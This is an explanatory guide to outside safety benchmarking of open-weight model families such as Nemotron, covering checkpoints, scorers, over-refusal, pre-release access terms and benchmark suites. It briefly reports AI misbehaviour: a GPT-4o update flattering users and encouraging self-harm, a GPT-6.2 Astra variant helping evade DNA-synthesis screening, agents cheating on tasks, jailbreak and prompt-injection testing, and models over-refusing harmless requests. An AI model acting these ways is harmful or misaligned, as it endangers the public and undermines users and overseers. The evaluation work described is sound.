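# Running outside safety benchmarks on open-weight language model families and reading the scores

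## What an outside safety evaluation of an open model family involves

In an outside safety evaluation, people who did not build an AI model measure how it behaves when users ask for dangerous or harmful help. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test requests and a fixed way of marking the answers, and report the result as a percentage. Developers run such tests on their own models too, and some publish the full recipe. NVIDIA concedes in *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on its own language models, that a published recipe makes a result reproducible but not independent. It asks anyone who cites a score to name who ran the test, on which exact version of the model, with what software and when, and safety scores need at least these details.

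### Weights, families and checkpoints

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and ordinary software uses them to turn a request into an answer, one fragment of text (a token) at a time. Most people use a model through a company's website or app, and the file never leaves the company's computers. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use only this criterion in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, so a model counts as open-weight whether or not its developer also releases the training data or code.

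Developers usually release such files as a model family, a set of related models under one name that differ in size, training stage, reasoning mode or numerical precision. The models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family differ in all four respects. The third generation came out in stages between December 2025 and June 2026, and its main text models are Nano, with 30 billion parameters, Super, with 120 billion, and Ultra, with 550 billion. The 3.5 series that followed includes Lightning, another 30-billion-parameter model, released in August 2026, and Super VL, released in October, which accepts images, documents and video as well as text (NVIDIA, 2026). On 1 December NVIDIA announced a fourth generation, but the first of those models will not arrive until early 2027, so an evaluator starting now would test the 3.5 series.

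Precision is the least visible of the four differences. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and it can change how the model behaves. *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026) describes an extreme case, Bolt, a 74-billion-parameter relative of Super VL that NVIDIA compressed to 2 bits per weight so that it fits in 24 gigabytes of memory on a workstation. The reference version of Lightning uses 16 bits. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, tested a 4-bit version of Lightning and found minimal loss compared with the higher-precision weights. But that test measured capability, and a model's refusals can change even if it still answers science questions equally well.

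Training stage matters more for safety than size does. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text and only later teach it to follow instructions and decline some of them. FriendliAI, a hosting company, offers the early version of Lightning, which had received none of that later training from NVIDIA and is therefore unlikely to refuse much. The remaining difference is reasoning mode, a setting that makes the model write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Nemotron doesn't need a separate file for this mode because users can switch it on or off with each request.

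An evaluator tests a checkpoint, which is one exact saved state of a model's weights. The technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* lists four for a single model: an early-stage version, a finished version at 16 bits, and two compressed copies of the finished one. Loose names make it easy to confuse checkpoints. Nano and Lightning have the same number of parameters, 31,577,937,344, so "the 30B Nemotron" could mean either of two models with different training, each available at more than one precision.

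### The four parts of a safety benchmark

A score depends on the prompts, the run configuration, the scorer and the aggregation. Two requests from Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) illustrate what each contributes. An analyst at a defence agency uses an open-weight model on a network with no outside connection. The analyst first asks for a summary of public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause such an accident, presenting the request as a training exercise. Both requests concern the same subject, so a crude safeguard that reacts to alarming words would treat them alike.

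The **prompts** are the test requests. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, built its FORTRESS benchmark from 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. The benchmark covers national security and public safety risks. One of the analyst's two requests would count as dangerous and the other as harmless.

The **run configuration** is everything besides the weights that affects the answers, including the chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's), the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the request), the reasoning mode, the precision, the sampling settings, the length limits and the serving software. For Lightning, NVIDIA (2026) leaves reasoning on by default and recommends sampling settings that make the choice of each token partly random, so the model can refuse a request on one run and answer it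 on the next. The configuration can affect scores greatly. On the FORTRESS scale of adversarial risk, where lower is better, Scale AI tested the same release of Lightning on the same benchmark and recorded 25.8 with reasoning on and 56.4 with reasoning off.

The **scorer** is the whole procedure that turns an answer into a score: a judge, a rubric, a scale and a threshold. The judge is the person, classifier or language model that applies the rubric. For the first request, the rubric might ask whether the analyst got the summary, and for the second, whether the answer gave usable help towards causing an accident. Suppose the model declines the second request but adds a general paragraph about why such plants fail. A judge might give that answer 2 on a five-point scale of harm. It passes if the evaluator counts 3 and above as unsafe, but would fail under a stricter threshold. Harmless requests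 raise the same difficulty. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), a Stanford suite of five benchmarks, includes one whose labels are full refusal, partial refusal and full compliance, and somebody has to decide whether a partial refusal counts as refusal or compliance. Judges also make mistakes, even when the rubric is clear.

The last step, aggregation, turns a thousand labels into one or two numbers. If the judge finds 60 of the 500 answers to dangerous prompts unsafe, and the model declines 40 of the 500 harmless prompts, the unsafe-answer rate is 12% and the refusal rate on harmless prompts is 8%. The analyst's two requests, one safely declined and the other properly answered, don't count as failures, but each is one of the 500 prompts in its set, so a different verdict on either would have raised that set's failure rate by 0.2 percentage points.

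Combining scores from several benchmarks hides bigger choices. Kaiyom and colleagues weight their five benchmarks equally when averaging the scores, so a set of 100 plainly unsafe prompts counts as much as a set of 58,492 questions about social bias. A higher score means less risk on their scale but more risk on the FORTRESS scale.

### Why one rate is not enough

The 12% in the example is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests that get an answer the scorer judges unsafe. The 8% is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. A model over-refuses, for example, when it lectures a programmer about violence instead of explaining how to "kill" a stuck process. Comparing the model above with two imaginary ones shows why evaluators need both rates.

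| Model | Unsafe-response rate (500 harmful requests) | Over-refusal rate (500 harmless requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request | 0% | 100% |
| Complies with every request | 100% | 0% |
| Tells most of them apart | 12% | 8% |

Ranking these models on the first column alone would put the useless model on top. Real models show a milder version of the same tradeoff. When Scale AI gave Lightning further safety training, the first stage lowered its risk score, with reasoning on, from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later stages lowered it to 15.3, but over the whole course of training the over-refusal score rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who will use the model and for what, and judging it requires both scores.

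### What changes when the weights are open

The developer of a closed model sets most of the run configuration, so an evaluator can test something close to what the public will get, but users of an open-weight model set it themselves. NVIDIA's instructions for Lightning cover a 16-bit version on data-centre hardware and a heavily compressed one on a gaming card, each with reasoning on or off. For most Nemotron models, the files in GGUF, a format popular for running models on home computers, come from the user community rather than NVIDIA. No evaluator can test every combination, so each safety score for Lightning applies only to the configuration tested, and some configurations represent real use better than others.

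An open-weight model can also run without any filter between it and the user. Companies that host their own models rely heavily on system-level safeguards, which are filters or classifiers outside the model that block requests or answers. Casper and colleagues think such tools are well worth releasing alongside open weights, but point out that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable them. NVIDIA offers one, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, as a separate model, which the person running Lightning may or may not install. On the analyst's closed network, the model has to tell the two requests apart by itself. The basic evaluation therefore tests the model alone. A run with the filter is also worth doing, but it measures a different system and needs its own line in the results.

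Users can also alter the weights. Further training can remove a model's safeguards, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that this can happen even when the user means no harm. Such retraining is the advertised use of an open-weight model. NVIDIA presents Super VL as a base for customers to train on their own data, and names Scale AI, Ramp and AI21 among the organisations that have already done so. A benchmark score applies only to the checkpoint that the evaluator ran, so a retrained version has no score. Casper and colleagues want evaluators to test separately how well safeguards survive tampering, since an ordinary benchmark run on the released weights doesn't measure this.

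Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can stop distributing it but cannot retrieve the copies, and has no central record of what people do with them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A serious finding is therefore far more useful before release than after, which is the argument for pre-release access, an outside evaluator's use of a model before the public can use it.

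Open weights make published scores easier to check. Kaiyom and colleagues complain that when outside groups test closed models before launch, the wider community cannot corroborate the results. But anyone who doubts a published score for Lightning can download the same checkpoint and rerun the test, even years later.

### Related kinds of test, and who does the work

Two other activities are often called safety evaluation. In open-ended red teaming, people or programs search for whatever makes a particular model fail, adapting as they learn. They find failures that no fixed list contains, but how many they find depends on their skill and time, so the counts for different models are hard to compare. A benchmark run instead puts the same requests to every model. The two methods can overlap. The Stanford suite reuses 38,961 recorded red-team attacks as fixed prompts, and when Kaiyom and colleagues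 ran nine models on a version of one benchmark with automatically generated adversarial text, the models' safety scores were 25.9% lower on average than on the plain version. Dangerous-capability tests, such as hacking exercises or examinations in hazardous biology, measure whether a model could give serious help with something harmful, rather than whether it would agree to. This distinction matters especially for open weights, because a later user can train away a model's refusals while the capability remains.

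Government institutes, universities, nonprofits and companies all run outside safety evaluations. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, and under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it once published results for five models without naming them. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models produced HELM Safety, which covers 24 models and puts its results on a public leaderboard. METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research have tested closed models before launch. Among companies, Artificial Analysis mostly measures capability, while Scale AI runs FORTRESS as a public leaderboard. Scale is only partly independent of NVIDIA. Its *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) advertises the retraining of Nemotron as a paid service. The improved Lightning scores it reports may well be right, but they come from Scale's own benchmark,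 applied to a model that Scale had trained.

### From 12 benchmarks in 102

For years, evaluators had many safety benchmarks to choose from but little agreement on which to use. In a survey, Röttger and colleagues counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, but as of March 2024, evaluations of state-of-the-art models had used only 12 of them. Kaiyom and colleagues took this survey as a starting point for HELM Safety.

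Researchers have published more benchmarks since, and more countries have set up safety institutes, but reporting on shared safety tests has hardly spread. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares what the developers of seven leading models disclosed, three of them open-weight (DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large). Nearly all reported results on the standard capability benchmarks. Most cells in the matching safety and responsibility table are empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the benchmarks. The survey covered benchmarks that anyone had used, whereas Stanford HAI counted only what developers chose to report, so the two findings can't be compared to show a trend. Stanford HAI also acknowledges that the companies do much internal testing that they never publish in comparable form. Outside evaluators have not filled the gap, because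 the best-known public ranking sites concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics.

In late 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, the newest attempt at a common set of safety tests for open-weight models. The open suite, which includes contributions from Microsoft and other partners, sorts the risks of deploying these models into categories and supplies tests for them. Anyone can run it on NVIDIA's Nemotron models or on a competitor's. But NVIDIA helped design a test that measures its own models, and an outside evaluator who uses the suite also adopts NVIDIA's view of which risks count.

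## Agreeing access before release

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an evaluator can test them without anyone's permission. Before release, the developer holds the only copies and decides who may use them, for how long and on what terms. Those terms limit what the evaluator can find and what the public will hear about it, so the two sides should agree on them in writing before the first run. OpenAI has published parts of its agreements with evaluators, which mostly cover closed models. Some of the choices in those agreements would be judged differently for a model whose weights are about to become public.

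### Which model, and where it runs

An evaluator can ask for both an early checkpoint and a late one. The early checkpoint gives the developer time to fix what the evaluator finds, but its scores may not hold for the released model. Scores from the late checkpoint describe the release better but come when the developer has little time to act on them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reports that outside assessors of o3, one of its closed models, received early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates.

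Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint comes too late for some risks, because a model used inside the company can do damage long before launch. It cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The argument is about how a company uses its own unreleased models. An evaluator who wants to know how a model will answer the public still needs the final checkpoint above all.

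The developer and the evaluator also have to agree on which models in the family to test. A developer in a hurry may offer only the largest model. It probably has the most dangerous capabilities, but far more people own a machine that can run the small ones. The evaluator should ask for every size and precision that the developer plans to publish. If there isn't time to test them all, the two sides should choose before anyone has seen a score, so that neither can pick the models whose scores suit it.

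The developer can then hand over the files or host the model and let the evaluator send requests to it. An evaluator who has the files controls the run settings, knows that no hidden filter is running and never has to show the developer the test prompts. But big models need expensive hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, Nemotron 3 Ultra takes up about 1.1 terabytes, against 63 gigabytes for Lightning. A leak would also, in effect, release the model early. Hosting avoids both problems, but the evaluator then has to trust the developer about which model is answering.

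Hosted models often come with filters, which the developer should turn off for the basic run. Evaluators who want to measure capability as well as refusals also ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer trained to answer everything. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), groups working on biology and cybersecurity tested its models with and without safety measures. Helpful-only versions are dangerous if misused, so OpenAI provides them only when a test requires them and under strict security.

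### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these choices by what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it and how long the evaluator has. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings and some ability to retrain it. White-box access opens everything, including the internal calculations. The paper builds three access levels from these elements.

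| Level | Use of the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version and the option to turn filters off | System prompt, topics covered in training, brief statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also retraining on the evaluator's own data, changes to sampling settings, and the probability of each token | Also the developer's sampling settings and its test methods in detail | At least 20 business days |
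| AL3 | Also full access to internal calculations, and retraining towards any goal | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and complete internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

An ordinary benchmark run needs little more than AL1. AL2 would make it more precise, because token probabilities let an evaluator estimate how likely an answer is without asking the same question many times. An evaluator needs to retrain the model to test whether its safeguards survive tampering, and Charnock and colleagues consider retraining especially valuable for models that users will be able to modify.

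Developers hesitate to grant the higher levels of access because an evaluator could use them to reconstruct a secret model. This concern no longer applies once an open-weight family is released, since everyone who downloads the weights gets white-box access. A leak before then would still take away the developer's option to cancel the release. The developer can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting the evaluator work with them there.

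A developer may publish a model's weights but keep other information about it secret, such as its training data. Full internal test reports help an evaluator catch mistakes in its own tests or the developer's, but they can contain hazardous details or trade secrets. A formal statement from the developer is an easier option. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was more useful than no statement, but METR had to take it on trust.

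The levels are also an attempt to interpret European rules. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code doesn't spell out what that involves, but it names three standards that could count as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. This is their own reading, and they expect others to disagree. Smaller models in an open family may fall outside these rules.

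The Code is more definite about time and considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had less. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, and as of January 2026, no leading company appeared to have given anyone more than 20 business days. In a short period, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and catch obvious failures, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun tests that went wrong. A longer period takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch. The model may also change so much in that time that early results no longer apply.

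### SecureBio's three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

A model can change during testing, as happened when SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. The model is closed, so outsiders never received its weights. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), access began on 26 October 2026, and SecureBio delivered its first findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated configurations on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The testing took three working weeks, one week less than the Code's 20 business days.

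SecureBio received several variants. One had OpenAI's biological filters turned off, others had the full set of safeguards planned for the public, and one, which OpenAI never released, had no biological safeguards. Comparing them made it possible to separate the model's capabilities from its tendency to refuse. On a test of difficult virology questions, the variant with filters off scored about 61%, against 21.6% for human experts. That score excludes questions the model refused, so it reflects the model's knowledge rather than the help a member of the public would get.

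The most important finding came from a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent will help evade the safety checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. With filters off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request, but the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, which SecureBio considered risky because the advice could still apply to dangerous sequences. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused every request with filters off. The variants with full safeguards had blocked every request throughout.

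SecureBio says all these variants have the same underlying checkpoint but different safeguard configurations. An evaluator who recorded only the checkpoint would therefore have had two results for the same test, 2.1% and 100%, under one label. Every result needs the exact variant's name and the date the developer supplied it, and the agreement should require the developer to announce each change.

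The agreement should also reserve time for a second round of testing. SecureBio had a week between the updated configurations and its final report. Since a safety update can raise over-refusal, the evaluator has to repeat the harmless prompts as well as the dangerous ones. The second result on the original benchmark is weaker evidence than the first, because the developer now knows where the model failed and might have fixed only the cases that the benchmark covers. The evaluator can check for this by withholding some similar prompts from the interim report and using them only on the updated model.

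The fault mattered less for GPT-6.2 Astra than it would have for an open-weight model, because OpenAI's filters would have caught the requests even if OpenAI had launched the first variant. If OpenAI had published the weights of a model that behaved like this, anyone running it without a filter would have got the 2.1% version.

### Reviewing the developer's tests instead

Before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight family, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. Its researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, reports that the retrained model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. The release might have slightly increased the biological capabilities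 available from open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The outside assessors reviewed the experiment rather than repeating it. Over several weeks, OpenAI showed them records of its test runs and details of the retraining, and they recommended improvements. OpenAI reports that it changed the final procedure in response to their comments, and that it published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the rest. It chose a review because few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment and expertise to retrain models on that scale.

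This is a reasonable argument for that experiment. Reviewers can notice that a developer has tested the wrong thing or given up too early, and their advice may be more useful than a weak attempt to copy the work. But they depend on the developer's runs, so they would probably have missed any error by OpenAI's researchers that didn't appear in the records. The argument also doesn't extend to an ordinary safety benchmark. Sending a few thousand prompts to a finished model takes far less equipment than retraining it, so a developer could let outsiders run the benchmark themselves instead of only reviewing its results.

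### Data, money and the right to publish

Whoever hosts the model can normally record the prompts. A developer has good reason to keep these records, since it can use them to check whether an evaluator is misusing a dangerous version. But a private benchmark loses much of its value if the prompts end up in the developer's training data. OpenAI has offered not to store an evaluator's requests ("zero-data retention") where an evaluation needs it. If a developer refuses this, the evaluator can insist on a deletion date and a ban on training with the prompts, or ask for the weights.

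Evaluators and developers also need to agree on payment. Evaluators who can't charge for thorough testing may have to depend on donors or do less of it, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or in credits for using its models, and never makes payment depend on the result, though some assessors decline. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that will examine OpenAI's internal safety tests, accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

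Publication terms are harder to settle. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything from the work. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract were also confidential, so a tester who thought the terms unfair could not disclose them. OpenAI says it reviews drafts to protect secrets and check facts, and it points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and others that it cleared. Those reports show that testers could get approval, but not how often they left something out because they expected a refusal.

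Developers have a case for some delay, because a report on a weak safeguard can help attackers until someone repairs it. In September 2026, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. They would give developers time to fix findings before publication and let them request redactions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). In the principles, OpenAI also promises assessors enough access to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. With open weights, the case for delay is strongest before release, when a fix can still reach every user. After release, people who keep using the faulty version need to know about the fault.

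OpenAI put some of this into practice on 16 November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Their staff will work inside OpenAI, which is a much bigger undertaking than a benchmark run, but an evaluator could borrow several of the terms. Transluce's six-week agreement gives it editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may tell readers if the redactions seriously affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted report.

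Apollo Research obtained similar rights for its four-month project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may also describe the conditions of its work in public, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the deal. This is clearly better than a contract whose terms were confidential.

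Critics still think that OpenAI has too much control. It approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and forbids Transluce to publish results about models that remain internal. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but agrees that it doesn't meet that promise. OpenAI replied to NPR that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships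 over time.

Within three weeks of the announcement, the parties were arguing about what they had agreed. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports a complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, an agreement that listed the exact models, checkpoints and tests would have left less room for argument.

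An evaluator of an open-weight family can negotiate from a stronger position, because the developer can't stop anyone from testing the model after release. A fair agreement would give the developer a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to correct factual errors and begin repairs, after which the evaluator would publish with or without its consent. The developer could ask the evaluator to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, and the evaluator could disclose that it had removed something and how much that mattered. The evaluator should also reserve the right to publish the test conditions. For this purpose, SecureBio and Transluce both use AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations.

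### Matching the released files to the tested ones

Developers often keep working on a model until the last days before launch, so the evaluator has to check that the released version is the one in the report. An evaluator who had the files before release can do this with hashes, which are short strings that a program calculates from a file's contents and that change if even one character of the file changes. The evaluator records a hash for every file on arrival, then downloads the public release and checks that its hashes match. The check should include the chat template and the settings files as well as the weights.

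If all the hashes match, the files are the same. A mismatch needs investigation but doesn't prove that the model has changed, because the developer may have split the same weights into a different number of files. In that case, the evaluator can compare the weights directly. Each compressed version needs its own check because compression changes the files.

An evaluator who used a hosted model has no files to compare and must rerun some of the prompts on the public release. The sample has to be fairly large to catch a small change. Suppose the verdict would differ on 10 of 500 prompts. A random sample of 50 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a sample of about 130 raises that to 95%. Randomness in the model's output will also flip some verdicts, so the evaluator should run the same sample twice on the hosted model beforehand to see how many flips to expect.

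With open weights, the evaluator can also rerun the whole benchmark on the public files and report those scores as the main result, keeping the earlier scores as a record of what the developer knew before launch. Rerunning may make publication easier too, since one of the contract excerpts from OpenAI lifts confidentiality from noncommercial research to the extent that its results come from the publicly released version of a model.

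## Choosing benchmarks for the claim to be tested

An evaluator should write down the claim before choosing benchmarks. Suppose a developer wants to tell the public that its new open-weight model "declines requests for weapons help and still answers ordinary chemistry questions". No well-known suite tests exactly that claim, and an evaluator who picks the suites first will probably end up with scores for a similar but different claim.

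### From the claim to the tests

The term "weapons" covers several topics. The public part of *FORTRESS* has 65 dangerous prompts on explosives, 37 on chemical weapons and 9 on illegal weapons (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). A claim about chemical weapons alone would rest on those 37 prompts, and one changed verdict would move the failure rate by 2.7 percentage points. The evaluator can widen the claim or write more prompts on chemical weapons.

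"Declines" is ambiguous too. A model may refuse a blunt request but grant the same request when the user disguises it, so the evaluator needs prompts of both kinds. Testing "still answers" requires harmless requests about chemistry in particular, because a model that answers a programmer's question about "killing" a process may still refuse a student who asks why some cleaning products shouldn't be mixed. A model can also answer the student but get the chemistry wrong. The developer's claim therefore needs four tests: blunt weapons requests, disguised weapons requests, harmless chemistry requests scored for refusal, and chemistry questions scored for correctness.

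An evaluator who is short of time should still keep the harmless requests. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on more than 120 models and found that a model can score 99.3 on safety while refusing one harmless request in three.

None of these four tests would support a claim that the model is fit for use in hiring. Scale AI's test for that claim includes 260 requests to profile people, for example by flagging which job candidates are probably foreign-born. Each request is paired with a lawful version of the same task that leaves out the profiling. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, as released, declined only 8% of the profiling requests. Apart from refusal, the test also checks whether the model's decision changes when a name or a school is changed in an otherwise identical file.

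Claims about agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, need tests with several steps. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) pairs 100 risky sequences of actions with 100 harmless ones that end in the same action, so the risk depends on what happened earlier. For instance, emailing a file to a customer may be fine unless a previous message restricted the file to staff. A benchmark that sends one prompt and scores one answer can't detect that kind of failure.

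Privacy also needs its own tests. Deniz and colleagues found that privacy scores were almost unrelated to the other scores, and that GPT-5 scored 21.7 points lower than its predecessor on privacy but 3.8 points higher overall. A claim that the model doesn't know enough to help build a weapon would need a capability test with refusals suppressed.

The evaluator should publish the reasoning that leads from the claim to the tests. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) does this on a larger scale by letting readers trace each risk score to the benchmarks behind it. Its code and data are public, so anyone who disagrees with a link between a risk and a benchmark can change it. A single evaluation needs only one page, which should list each phrase of the claim, the test for it, and anything in the phrase that no test covers.

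### What the main suites contain

Evaluators of an open-weight model family usually consider six suites. MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes people from universities and companies, runs AILuminate. Scale AI's *Fortress* is the current leaderboard for the FORTRESS benchmark, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* collects 81 models' answers to the benchmark of the same name. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the results of the company's own tests.

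| Suite and version | Maker | Items | Harms covered | Languages | Scorer | Public or private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate Safety v1.0 | MLCommons | 24,000 prompts per language | 12 hazards, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and privacy | English, French | Several language models trained as judges, with some human checks | Half public, half private |
| HELM Safety v1.17.0 | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | Five benchmarks, of 100 to 58,492 items | Unsafe requests, adversarial attacks, social bias, over-refusal | English | Language-model judges; an answer key for the bias questions | Public |
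| FORTRESS (2025) | Scale AI | Over 1,010 dangerous prompts; the 500 public ones have 500 harmless counterparts | Weapons and explosives, political violence and terrorism, crime and fraud | English | Three language-model judges, with a separate rubric for each prompt | 500 dangerous prompts public, the rest private |
| XSTest (original set) | Röttger and colleagues | 450 prompts | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, and unsafe lookalikes | English | Human annotators or a language-model judge | Public |
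| Model Risk Bench (December 2026) | NVIDIA, with Microsoft and other partners | Separate tests for each risk category | Risks to companies that deploy open-weight models | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Open suite |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (2 December 2026) | Gray Swan | 17 benchmarks | Nine risk areas, including chemical, biological, manipulation and loss of control | Not given on the home page | Depends on the test | Private |

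AILuminate covers the widest range of harmful requests, but only one of its 12 hazards, indiscriminate weapons, closely matches the developer's claim. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of single prompts and single answers, which leaves out harms that build up over a conversation. The judges mark each answer as violating the standard or not. The top grade requires that fewer than 0.1% of answers violate the standard, so a model that refused everything would get it. The four lower grades depend on how a reference system performs, which complicates comparisons between versions. MLCommons lists Chinese as available in one place and as in development in another, so anyone who needs it should ask.

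MLCommons also has a draft AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark, v0.5, which measures how much a model's safety drops under adversarial prompts. It covers text and images, and so far concentrates on open-weight models. MLCommons doesn't name the models in the results, so an evaluator can't use the benchmark to look up a competing model's score.

HELM Safety is useful mainly because it already has results for many models. An evaluator who runs one of its five benchmarks with the same setup can compare new scores with those results. The setup includes the system prompt, and the XSTest answers that the AIMS Lab took from HELM Safety came from models without one. The bias questions, by far the largest of the five sets, don't help test a claim about weapons.

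XSTest is the over-refusal part of HELM Safety. Many of its prompts contain words with two meanings, figures of speech or references to historical events. OR-Bench, an alternative, uses near-safe requests on ten sensitive subjects, including violence, self-harm and deception. OR-Bench generates its prompts automatically, which produces far more of them than a small team could write by hand. The evaluator should read a sample before using it, since some of the supposedly harmless prompts may be harmful.

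Model Risk Bench grew out of guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026. In that guidance, the companies advise verifying where a model came from before testing it, according to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026). *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents the benchmark as a shared taxonomy of risks with evaluations and controls. It combines risk definitions, evaluation methods and further training to reduce the risks, according to a Chinese news report, *助力AI管控* (IT之家, 2026). Cisco contributed models and tools for purposes including code security, protecting personal information and tracing a model's origin.

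An evaluator can use the categories in Model Risk Bench to check which risks a claim ignores. But the package also recommends training techniques, and if a developer has used them, a good score on the matching tests may partly reflect training that resembled the test. The evaluator should ask whether the developer used these techniques and include at least one test from elsewhere.

Gray Swan's tracker covers chatbots and agents. Its chemical and biological tests measure how often an attack succeeds on the first attempt, including attacks spread over several messages, and each has results for 54 models. Another test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions, so its tests can include methods that a small evaluation team would not think of. But outside evaluators can't run the private tests themselves,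 so they have to cite Gray Swan's results or ask the company to test the model. They also need to check the model label on each result. For example, on 2 December 2026 Gray Swan added prompt-injection results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)", and anyone citing them should find out how that version differs from the one NVIDIA released.

### How FORTRESS works

Scale AI's red teamers wrote the dangerous FORTRESS prompts between 24 March and 18 April 2025. They tried disguised requests on current models until one succeeded, then put it into a single message, which another expert reviewed. These prompts are harder than ordinary requests, but they may be unfairly hard for models like the ones used to develop them. To limit this, the red teamers split their attempts about equally among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a group of other developers.

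Of the 500 public prompts, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 132 concern political violence and terrorism, and 188 concern crime and fraud. Knight and colleagues left out hacking, partly because they could not find an objective threshold that an automatic judge could apply.

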